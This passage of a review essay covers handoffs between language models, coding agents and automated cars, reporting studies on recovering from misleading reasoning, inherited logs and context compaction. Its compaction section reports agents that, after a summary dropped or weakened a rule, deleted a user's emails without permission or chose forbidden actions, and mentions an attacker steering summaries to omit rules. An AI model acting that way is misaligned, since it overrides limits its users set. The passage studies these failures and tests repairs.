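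A switch at the last turn leaves no time for an effect to grow. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) reports a longer test, in which Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters alternated over ten CoQA turns. When the large model handed over to the small one, the small model's shortfall against its usual score grew by 0.33 points a turn. In the other direction, the shortfall grew by 1.7 points between the first turn and the tenth. These figures include errors from a shortcut that translates one model's internal calculations into the other's so that the receiving model doesn't have to reread the conversation. The shortfall grew much more slowly than in the quadratic worst case, at least for two closely related models answering questions about a passage they could still consult. Ganz and colleagues likewise found little loss in coding conversations where a stronger GPT model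 took over early, midway or late. It scored between 94 and 96, compared with 95 when it worked alone.

### Recovering from a misleading passage

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A receiver that takes over partway through inherits an unfinished argument that may not lead to an answer. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two versions of this situation, one with a harmful passage and one with a helpful one.

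The *recoverability* test uses questions that the model can already answer. Li and Goyal cut off a model's reasoning after 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its usual length and inserted the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on a different question, introduced by "Wait. Let me think". The model then continued from there. For the main comparison, they used 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had answered correctly in eight out of eight attempts, so nearly every failure is due to the insertion.

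On average, the models still reached the right answer in 74.9% of these runs. Skill at mathematics did not predict how often a model recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark average, 82.6%, but recovered in only 33.4% of the runs. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model with a benchmark average of 59.9%, recovered in 98.4%. In coding, where the average recovery rate was 59.1%, the three models with the highest benchmark scores all recovered less than half the time.

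Insertions at the beginning usually did the most damage. R1-Qwen-32B recovered in 21.0% of runs when the foreign passage came first and in 70.5% when it came a fifth of the way through. Models tend to open their reasoning by restating the question, and the inserted passage took the place of that restatement. When Li and Goyal left the model's own first paragraph in place, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate for the earliest insertion rose to 74.5%. The question was already in the context, so the restatement added no information. It may have helped because it put the right problem at the start of the reasoning the model was continuing.

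Each model was reading its own words, so this was not quite a handoff. Li and Goyal therefore repeated the test with passages from five other models, and the results hardly changed, at 33.9% for AM-Thinking-32B and 97.5% for Qwen3-1.7B. Another author's unfamiliar style therefore seems to matter less than the irrelevant content. In a real handoff, the sender would more often leave a plausible mistake about the right question, which could be easier to build on or harder to notice than a passage about the wrong question.

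The score measures how often a given model ignores the passage and returns to the question. Despite the score's name, this is different from recoverability in the previous section's sense, which depends on whether a competent agent could do so. The task is highly recoverable in that sense, but AM-Thinking-32B usually fails to recover, like the cloned policy in Spencer and colleagues' easiest problem.

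### Continuing a stronger model's reasoning

In the *guidability* test, models inherit good text. Li and Goyal chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, gave it the first 20 to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning, and let it finish. They ran the mathematics part on ten models, because the other five solved nearly everything unaided. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On problems chosen separately for each model, the best result was 35.0% and the average was 26.7%. Even that average overstates how well the models continued the reasoning, since 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the right answer, which the models sometimes rejected.

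In a control experiment, models continued another model's reasoning on problems they could solve by themselves, and they succeeded in at least 98% of the runs. This is evidence against the explanation that unfamiliar text causes the failures. Li and Goyal conclude that the limit is the models' ability. A good opening does not help much if the rest of the solution is still too hard for the receiving model.

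Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Reasoning that Travels*. They split the reasoning of three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models progressively more of it. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the weaker models came within 0.17 percentage points of the stronger ones, on average, once they had the complete reasoning. This mostly shows that they could copy the answer. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the answer had appeared in the reasoning they were given. But when they could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before it had appeared.

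This last figure is a share of the successes, so it doesn't measure how often guidance succeeds, and it includes problems that the weaker model could have solved anyway. Cheng and colleagues did find 494 partial texts that led a receiver to a correct answer it had not reached unaided, before the text gave the answer away. About half supplied a general approach and half supplied intermediate results. Cheng and colleagues counted a success if any of the ten cuts worked, whereas Li and Goyal averaged over all their cuts and chose problems for their difficulty. The two results are compatible because the right piece of an argument can help a weaker model solve a problem it usually couldn't, but a randomly timed handoff on a very hard problem will seldom supply that piece.

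A good sender can even make things worse. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interrupted two models' solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and had smaller models finish them. They cut each solution where it had accumulated 25, 50 and 75% of its total log-probability, points that only roughly match the same percentages of its length.

| Sender (accuracy alone) | Receiver | Receiver alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
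|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (60.8%) | Llama 8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama 70B (60.8%) | Gemma 1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 4B (68.1%) | Llama 8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 4B (68.1%) | Gemma 1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The inherited-state penalty here is the receiver's accuracy when it works alone minus its accuracy when it continues after the cut, since only the final answer counts. For Llama 8B, the penalty is positive after an early cut, whichever model wrote the opening, and negative after a late one. With 5,000 problems, a drop of 5.6 points is too large to be sampling noise. But the prompt for continuing a solution also differed from the prompt for working alone. Having Llama 8B continue its own interrupted solutions under the same continuation prompt would help separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of inheriting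 another model's text.

Lu and colleagues conclude that handoffs work better within a family of models. The table does not clearly support this, as Llama 8B did better at every cut after Gemma 4B's openings than after the larger Llama model's. Gemma 4B was also the more accurate sender, which may explain the difference. The evidence from conversations is mixed too. Switches between GPT-5 models changed Khraishi and colleagues' CoQA scores by at most 1.3 points, but on Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano gained 9.6 points from GPT-5-mini's opening turns.

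### How training affects recovery

Developers often train a small model on solutions written by a larger one, a form of behaviour cloning known as *distillation*. Li and Goyal distilled models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters using only correct solutions from three teachers (AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B). The students had similar benchmark scores, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B were significantly worse at recovering from a misleading passage, as their teacher was. A solution with a correct final answer is therefore not necessarily a good example for teaching a model to recover. The student presumably also picks up something of how the teacher reasons, such as how readily it goes back over earlier steps.

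Li and Goyal then trained the weakest students further by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers in its own attempts. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9%, compared with 5.4 to 7.6% for the benchmark score, and the gap to the other teachers' students closed. Li and Goyal suggest that the students learned from their own failed attempts what to do once the reasoning has gone wrong. The steering program in the racing game needed similar practice.

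Reinforcement learning does not reliably produce this benefit. AM-Thinking-32B itself had a round of it after distillation, and Qwen3-32B, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, recovered less often than the distilled Qwen3-1.7B (71.8% against 98.4%). The controlled experiment shows that reinforcement learning can repair the weakness in two small models, but it does not show which features of a full-scale training programme determine how often a model recovers.

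### Errors in the context that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately simple task to measure how a language model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy. The context contains a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

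Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% a turn, its chance of a flawless run would have stayed above 50% until turn 69, since $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$, so its accuracy must have fallen. Carrying a wrong total forward does not alone explain the fall, because Sinha and colleagues mark a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

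Either the length of the context or the errors in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. In effect, the model took over from a sender whose error rate they had set. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the first turn, so length alone does some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of errors rose.

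Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suspect it comes from how language models learn. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to add another mistake to a text full of them. The same tendency helps when the context contains good examples, and larger models are better at picking up either kind of pattern.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They had gone through reinforcement learning, and the software also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so either could be the cause. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. That is a sound way to treat an unreliable sender, but it only works if the original evidence is still available, as the words and numbers were here. Telling models to check their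 previous totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Khraishi and colleagues set their models to low reasoning effort wherever they could, so their switch effects might shrink if the receivers reasoned for longer.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated agent failures from three benchmarks that are closer to real work than adding up numbers. They judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating or building on an earlier mistake. These figures depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and the log of a failed run cannot rule out that the agent repeated a mistake because it did not know any better.

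### Going back to the last sound step

If errors in the context cause further errors, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried the simplest method, showing the model only the most recent turns, and accuracy improved as they shortened this window. But the method suits a running total, because the latest total includes everything before it. In a conversation, it could remove an instruction that still applies.

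A more selective approach is to cut the text just before the first mistake and let the model try again. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. A much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, marked the steps that made a correct answer unreachable, and people checked its judgments. The researchers generated several new continuations from the last sound step. At least one continuation reached the right answer in just over 20% of the failed runs.

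So some failures come from an unlucky choice at one step, and the state before that step was still usable. In the large majority of cases, though, every new attempt failed even though the text contained no error. A stronger receiving model might have rescued more of them, but Zhu and colleagues had the same model continue its own text.

More than 85% of the marked mistakes came in the first 30% of the reasoning. After a mistake, the model usually continued with steps that followed plausibly from it, and failed runs were much longer than successful ones. If a model like this hands over a failing solution halfway through, the receiving model will probably inherit the decisive error and a lot of reasoning built on it.

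## Coding agents taking over half-finished work

A coding agent that takes over a task inherits edited files and a record of the earlier work. An experiment can keep the files fixed and vary only the record, so any difference in the results, apart from chance, comes from the record.

Two teams tested handoffs between coding agents in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Ganz and colleagues found that a strong model solved more tasks without seeing the log of the weaker model it took over from. KC and Budathoki found that the log helped every receiving model they tested. Both teams used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see.

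### Same files, different records

Ganz and colleagues used two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested *escalation*, a handoff from the weaker model to the stronger one, and *downshift*, a handoff in the other direction. The receiver always got the original task and the edited files. Its record took one of four forms:

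- the full log, with no notice that the model had changed
- a summary written by the sender
- a summary written by the receiver, which read the log once and then worked from its summary alone
- no log, only a note that a previous agent had worked on the task and left its changes in place.

Haiku takes about 80 steps on a typical task and Luna about 14, so the same step number would fall at different stages of their runs. The researchers therefore placed seven handoff points between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the sender's own run lengths, separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. On a medium task, Haiku handed over after 35 to 66 steps and Luna after 8 to 11. For each pair of models, two directions, seven handoff points and four records make 56 combinations. Adding a solo run by each model gives 58 runs per task, or 58,000 across the 500 tasks and two pairs.

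Many of these runs never reached a handoff. If Luna finishes a task in eight steps and the handoff is due after ten, the run doesn't measure how well Sol takes over. Including such runs would pull the scores for all four records towards Luna's own and shrink the differences between them. Ganz and colleagues therefore compare the records only on tasks where a handoff happened with all four, and score each model working alone on those same tasks.

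This rule selects tasks that take the sender longer, which tend to be the ones it is worse at. Luna alone solves 63.2% of the tasks that reach the three earliest handoff points, but 55.4% of those that reach the four later ones. Sol alone solves about 84% of both groups.

### The effect of the log depends on the direction

The table gives the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the average cost per task in dollars, which includes the sender's steps. The scores for a model working alone differ between escalation and downshift because the selected tasks differ.

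| | Claude escalation | GPT escalation | Claude downshift | GPT downshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% (0.40) | 58.7% (0.06) | 54.6% (0.41) | 63.6% (0.05) |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% (0.72) | 83.7% (0.47) | 75.8% (0.85) | 85.8% (0.47) |
| Full log | 69.2% (1.61) | 67.5% (0.36) | 65.6% (0.51) | 81.0% (0.41) |
| Sender's summary | 71.8% (0.75) | 68.8% (0.27) | 66.8% (0.52) | 79.8% (0.43) |
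| Receiver's summary | 69.6% (0.98) | 68.8% (0.43) | 63.7% (0.53) | 80.4% (0.42) |
| No log | 72.4% (0.81) | 79.7% (0.50) | 60.9% (0.59) | 75.4% (0.43) |
| Restart by stronger model | 79.2% (0.90) | 83.7% (0.51) | | |

To compare the pairs, Ganz and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the two models a handoff recovers. If $R$ is the share of tasks solved with the handoff, the recovered share is

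$$\frac{R - R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Averaged over the seven handoff points, escalation with the full log recovers 47% of the gap for Claude and 36% for GPT, compared with 64% and 84% without the log. Downshift does better with the log, recovering 50% for Claude and 79% for GPT, compared with 28% and 53% without it. Downshift with the full log is a reasonable bargain for the Claude pair, adding 11 points to Haiku's score for an extra $0.10 a task. For GPT, it keeps most of Sol's quality but saves only 6 cents.

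The reversal is unlikely to be chance. In escalation, dropping the log raises the success rate by 3.1 points for Claude (95% interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4). In downshift, it lowers the rate by 4.7 and 5.6 points, and both intervals again exclude zero. The ranking of the summaries is much less certain. When Opus is the receiver, having no log beats the sender's summary by 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.3. The researchers ran each combination once per task, so they could not measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

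Escalation was less effective when the handoff came later. With the full log, the Claude pair recovered 57% of the gap at the three earliest handoff points and 39% at the later ones, while the GPT pair recovered 44% and 30%. This would be expected if the decisive mistake tends to come early and the sender then builds on it, as Zhu and colleagues found in mathematics. In downshift, where a later handoff gives the strong model more of the task, the recovered share rose from 35% to 61% for Claude and barely changed for GPT.

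Good edits can help very little without an explanation. On easy tasks, Haiku solved 72.8% when it took over Opus's files with no log and 75.0% when it did all the work itself. The difference is small, but Opus's work gave Haiku no advantage on these tasks.

### What the receivers did with the log

The step counts suggest one way the log can hurt. Sol needs about 17 steps when it works from the start. When it took over from Luna, it took about 7 steps with the full log and about 15 without it, after subtracting Luna's 10 or so steps from the length of the whole run. Its solve rate was also 12 percentage points lower with the log. Sol may have accepted Luna's diagnosis and finished Luna's repair, whereas without the log it investigated the problem almost as thoroughly as it would have from the start.

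Opus doesn't fit this explanation so well. It took about 27 steps after the handoff with or without the log, compared with 31 when it did the task from the start. It also lost much less from seeing the log, about 3 points. The log did make each step more expensive, because every call to Opus included Haiku's long history. A step with the full log cost 2.2 times as much as one with the sender's summary, compared with 1.6 times for Sol.

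The missing log affected the weaker models differently. Without a log, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the handoff as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as it did with Sol's, presumably because they were working out again what the stronger model had already found. Each step cost about the same.

A receiver that gets the full log may also mistake the sender's words for its own. To test this, Ganz and colleagues added a message telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work. Opus's success rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, and the cost from $1.62 to $1.67. Without the log, its success rate on the same tasks was 72.1%, so the message closed less than half of a small gap.

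### Restarting from the original files

For the Claude pair, a restart was cheaper and more successful than a handoff with the full log. Even letting Haiku run to the end and then starting Opus afresh would have cost less than the handoff, at $1.12 a task. For GPT, the handoff with the full log was cheaper than a restart, at $0.36 against $0.51, but its success rate was 16 points lower.

Ganz and colleagues calculated the outcomes of these restarts instead of running them. They added the cost of the weaker model's abandoned steps to the cost of a separate run by the stronger model, and assumed that the restart would have had the same result as that run.

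The comparison between a restart and a handoff without the log is closer. For GPT, the restart costs one cent more and its solve rate is 4 points higher. For Claude, it is unclear which option costs less, because the no-log handoff cost $0.81 in the main analysis but $0.94 when the researchers recalculated it on a slightly different set of tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about all these figures. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function name that the problem report never mentions. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact wording of some problems, which means the models had seen those problems in training.

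The audit did not cover handoffs, but its findings suggest that familiar problems favour a restart. A model that remembers part of the official fix, or the name that the tests expect, can most easily apply that memory to the original files. A half-finished attempt that takes a different approach may lead it away from the remembered fix, even if the attempt is sound. Dropping the log might help for the same reason. On private code, a restart would lose this advantage, while the sender's work would be just as useful. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the comparison on unfamiliar code.

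Ganz and colleagues also tried two other kinds of task, always with the full log, and escalation recovered much more in both. In conversations that reveal the requirements one at a time, escalation recovered 86% of the gap for the Claude pair, while downshift recovered 31%. The last requirement arrives after the handoff, so only the receiver can solve the whole task, and it helps if the receiver is the strong model. On 200 questions that needed web searches, escalation from Luna to Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap, perhaps because facts found on the web are easier to reuse than a mistaken theory about a bug. But Luna's searches saved Sol only three of its usual 33 steps, and a restart was still cheaper.

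### Receivers of similar strength

KC and Budathoki studied models that are closer in ability. Their sender was Qwen3.6-27B, and their receivers were Qwen itself, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Devstral Small 2 (24 billion). They chose 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks estimated to take a human between 15 minutes and four hours. They interrupted Qwen after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result following an edit, and after the first edit following a failed test. Some runs never reached a failed test, so there were 181 handoff points instead of 225.

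The receiver got either no record, the full log, a free-form summary or structured notes. The table gives the median number of actions and observations after the handoff, with the share of tasks solved in brackets.

| Receiver | No record | Summary | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 (46.4%) | 53 (51.4%) | 41 (52.5%) |
| Gemma | 49 (42.5%) | 33 (44.2%) | 21 (49.2%) |
| Devstral | 175 (34.3%) | 123 (43.6%) | 73 (49.2%) |

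The full log cut the effort by more than half for every receiver and raised the solve rate by 6.1, 6.6 and 14.9 points. The 95% intervals for the two smaller gains start at 1.1 points, so those gains could be slight. Structured notes did about as well as summaries, and neither had a statistically significant effect on the solve rate for Qwen or Gemma.

The log was most useful after Qwen had reacted to a failed test. At those 31 points, Devstral solved 19.4% of the tasks without a record and 38.7% with the log. The files show what Qwen changed, but not which test failed or what Qwen was trying to fix.

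The log made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but the receivers read 50 to 59% fewer tokens in total because they needed far fewer steps. Opus, by contrast, saved hardly any steps and had to process the longer prompt at each one.

Shorter records sometimes left out information the receiver needed. In one task, only the receiver with the full log succeeded. In another, only the receiver with structured notes succeeded, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of Qwen's fix. In a third, the receiver failed with structured notes that left the test results unclear, but succeeded with either the full log or the summary.

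### Why the log helped in one study and hurt in the other

Tasks that the sender had already solved could explain part of the difference. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, Qwen's files would have passed the hidden tests, so the receiver only had to leave correct work alone, which can be difficult for an agent that has been told to continue. Devstral ended with a failing solution at 14 of these 61 points without a record, compared with 3 when it had the full log.

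Tasks that were already finished explain only part of the log's benefit, mainly for Devstral. With the log, Devstral solved 27 more tasks in total, and 11 of those came from points where the work was already correct. The same was true of 3 of Qwen's 11 extra solutions and 1 of Gemma's 12. At the 110 points where the task was unfinished and Qwen had broken nothing, the log still raised the solve rate by 3.6 percentage points for Qwen, 6.4 for Gemma and 10.9 for Devstral.

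Each receiver also gained four solutions from just ten points at which Qwen had broken something that used to work. If a log shows when a test began to fail, the receiver knows which edit to suspect. Ten cases are too few to say how large this effect is.

The two studies also gave receivers different instructions. KC and Budathoki told every receiver to treat the sender's account as historical notes, "not ground truth", and to check important claims against the files. They also presented the log as a document about another agent's work. Ganz and colleagues passed it on as the earlier part of the same conversation, with no warning. Their test of telling Opus about the change of model shows that knowing who wrote the log makes little difference by itself. But the message did not tell Opus to doubt the log, and they did not try it on the GPT pair, where the log did four times as much harm. A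 sceptical instruction might therefore remove much of the damage, although KC and Budathoki saw some receivers trust the sender's interpretation too much despite the warning.

Differences in task difficulty cannot reconcile the studies. KC and Budathoki left out the easiest tasks, and dropping the log helped Opus only on harder tasks. The recovered share rose from 49% to 71% on medium tasks but stayed at 38% on easy ones.

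The explanation that best fits the results is the relative strength of the two models. The log helped receivers that were weaker than the sender or about as strong, and hurt those that were much stronger. Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks without a log, gained the most from having one. A weak receiver can find things in a strong model's log that it would not have worked out by itself. A strong receiver reading a weaker model's log finds fewer useful things and more wrong turns that it would not have taken. When the models are about equal, the log mainly saves the receiver from repeating work.

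No experiment has varied the receiver's strength while keeping the sender, instructions and tasks the same. KC and Budathoki came closest in a follow-up that tested all nine sender-receiver pairings of their three models. The full log reduced effort in every pairing, but they report no solve rates for them, and none of the three models is far stronger than the others.

### Actions that a restart would repeat

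These agents all worked on files that a program can reset. In the invoice example from *Do Not Restart*, the sender has already paid but hasn't sent the receipt. The receiver could repeat the payment if it restarts, but it also can't report success until it sends the receipt.

*Do Not Restart* proposes a method called *residual completion*, in which the receiver does only what remains of the task:

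1. Before the receiver proposes anything, the method lists what is settled and what is still to do. It takes the settled part from choices that the user has confirmed and from receipts for completed actions. The receiver cannot change this list, so it cannot drop a duty by forgetting it.
2. The receiver plans the whole remainder of the task, using a copy of the environment if one is available.
3. A program compares the plan with the list. It rejects the plan if a duty has no matching action or if an action would repeat or undo something settled.
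4. The receiver carries out the approved plan, and a duty counts as done only when the real system returns a matching receipt.

The tests used five sets of tool-use tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini handing off to GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 took over with nothing added, the average success rate was 58.9% and the runs cost $68.82. Adding the list raised the success rate to 62.1%, adding a complete plan raised it to 65.4%, and adding the checks on that plan raised it to 70.8%, at a cost of $38.80. GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did the tasks from the start. These averages include the roughly 40% of runs that ended without a handoff, so the gain on handed-off tasks must be larger.

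The method depends on the list being complete. In an audit, the list contained 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required, and two of the six omissions led the agent to report success too early. If something goes wrong after the first real action, the method stops but does not undo the changes already made.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the example of a payment that goes through but whose response is lost, so an agent that retries pays twice. A refund does not fully repair this; *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

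An agent taking over can check for signs of an earlier action and repeat it only if it finds none. This works when the effect is visible by the time the agent looks. But one of the mail services in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* takes 120 seconds to show a sent message in its search results. An agent that checks too early sees no message, whether the previous agent's attempt failed or has just succeeded, so it can't tell whether sending again would supply a missing message or create a duplicate. The paper proves that no policy based only on such observations can avoid this problem when effects may appear late.

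A service can make retries safe with an *idempotency key*, a unique label attached to each request. If a second request has the same key, the service returns the first result and does nothing more, so a receiver with the sender's key can safely repeat the request until it gets an answer. If a summary mentions an attempted payment but leaves out the key, the receiver has no safe way to retry.

### Rules that exist only in the record

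The studies by Ganz and colleagues and by KC and Budathoki gave every receiver the original task, so no summary could lose the task's instructions. Agents on very long jobs often lack this protection. When the context is nearly full, the software prompts the model for a summary, deletes the rest and lets the model continue. This process, called *compaction*, amounts to a handoff from a model to itself with only the summary as a record.

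*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction in agents that had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The task had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

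The scores barely reflected this loss. Two models with million-token context windows scored about as well with many compactions as with few, because their work was still on disk and they could reread it. The rules were in the deleted part of the context, and the tests that determine the score do not check whether the agent still knows them. The experiment covered only two such programs, but the researchers found a similar pattern in records of real users' sessions. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

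An agent that resumes work from an incomplete summary can do harm immediately. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and tells the agent not to act until told to. The summary leaves out that condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker could influence the summary so that it omits a legitimate rule.

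A summary can also mention a rule but make it seem optional. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a document that nobody may share before a security review. A reviewing agent notes that the approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but asks to send the document anyway.

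In 1,296 simulated cases, the reviewing agent always identified the missing condition. When the handoff passed on that finding unchanged, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, the condition was weakened in 97.2% of handoffs, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the handoff left the approval for somebody else to sort out later, the condition was weakened less often (76.7%), but the next agent chose a forbidden action more often (60.8%).

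These rates do not show how often the problem occurs in practice. The tasks were artificial, some of the handoffs were meant to put pressure on the rule, and the receiving agent was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. The repairs are more informative because they were tested on the same 64 weakened handoffs. When those handoffs were left unchanged, the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Adding a full description of the condition, including who could approve the action and what to do in the meantime, reduced that to zero.

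Telling the agent to check for authorisation before acting was almost as effective, at 1.6%. But that instruction left the handoff text unchanged, so an agent that later received it without the instruction would face the original problem.

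## People taking over from automation

A car or an aircraft keeps moving while a person gets ready to control it, whereas a coding agent's files stay as they are while the receiver reads them. The person may not know what the machine has been doing, may misjudge how the controls will respond, and may have had little recent practice. A good record helps only with the first problem, and only if the person has time to read it.

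### Time to the first response

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 111 km/h, like the one on the exit ramp, covers about 84 metres in that time.

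The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so no single figure describes how long a person needs to take over. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which shows more clearly what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
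| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as reading | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The first row shows that takeover time partly measures how long drivers choose to take. In the experiment with the longest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers responded in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds, and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. The drivers with more time responded later but still had about 4 seconds left, compared with 1.9 for the others. Another review found that drivers with longer time budgets responded more slowly and took over better. A slow first response can therefore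 mean that the driver looked around before acting.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the takeover times are group averages, that individual drivers could take much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A car that gave every driver the average of 2.72 seconds would therefore leave many of them too little time. Takeover times also tend to vary more where the average is longer.

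Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The participants probably expected something to happen, and they took over one second faster the second time than the first. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for months is more like a participant taking over for the first time, and may be even slower.

### Steering well after taking over

*Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019) drew on 53 papers about leaving automated driving and found that researchers often judged success by reaction time and had done much less to explain the quality of the steering. When success is judged by reaction time, a driver counts as having taken over as soon as the brake or the wheel moves, even if the next few seconds go badly.

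They describe steering as a loop. The driver sees where the car is heading, turns the wheel and sees the result, and so learns how far to turn it for a given view of the road. He keeps adjusting this as the speed, load or road surface changes, a process called *calibration*. When software steers, the driver can still watch the road but no longer sees the effects of his own actions. He also tends to look at different things. People who are steering mostly look at the road one or two seconds ahead, while people shown the same scene without having to steer look further ahead.

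In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when drivers take back control of a car whose steering has changed. Kubota (2016) describes the procedure in an article for Stanford University. Twenty-two people drove a real car on a 15-second course, a straight followed by a lane change. They then took their hands off the wheel and the car drove itself back to the start. The researchers kept the steering normal for four rounds, altered it for ten and then restored it for six.

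One alteration changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so the same steering wheel movement turned the road wheels 7.5 times as far. This imitates a higher speed, at which a lane change needs a smaller movement of the hands. The drivers first turned the wheel too far and had to correct themselves. According to Mole and colleagues, their steering became as smooth as before within ten rounds, after more than a minute of practice. When the original ratio returned, the drivers turned the wheel too little and had to adapt again.

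Another change was to the steering torque, the force the driver feels at the wheel. Drivers needed no time to adapt to it, possibly because a heavier wheel still has to turn through the same angle, so the driver feels the difference at once and only has to push harder.

The researchers had told the drivers about the changes in advance, and the drivers could try out the steering on the straight, but they still steered differently in the lane change. So a person can have an accurate record of what has changed and still not make the right movements, which seem to come only with practice. By contrast, reading the log was often enough for a coding agent to continue the work.

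The disturbance was modest given how drastically the steering ratio changed. Nobody drove off the course, and an ordinary change of speed would presumably matter less. The experiment also doesn't show that being driven by a machine is enough to worsen a driver's calibration, because the steering had changed and any driver would have had to adjust to it.

In *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) tested whether drivers could adjust before taking over, just by watching the road. They tested 20 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds and drifted towards the outside of its lane. The driver then took the wheel and had 10 seconds to steer back to the middle.

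The car's real speed never changed, but in most trials the ground texture moved 50% too fast or too slowly, which made the car seem faster or slower than it was. In earlier experiments, drivers steered too far into a bend when the ground seemed to move too fast, and not far enough when it seemed too slow. If people can recalibrate by watching, a false speed shown only during the automated part should disturb their steering after they take over.

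When the speed illusion was present during manual driving, cars ran closer to the inside of the bend in "fast" trials than in "slow" trials. The 95% interval for the difference was 3.5 to 18 cm when the illusion lasted throughout, and 2.6 to 16.6 cm when it began at the takeover. When the illusion ended at the takeover, the interval was −7.5 to 2.2 cm, which is consistent with no effect.

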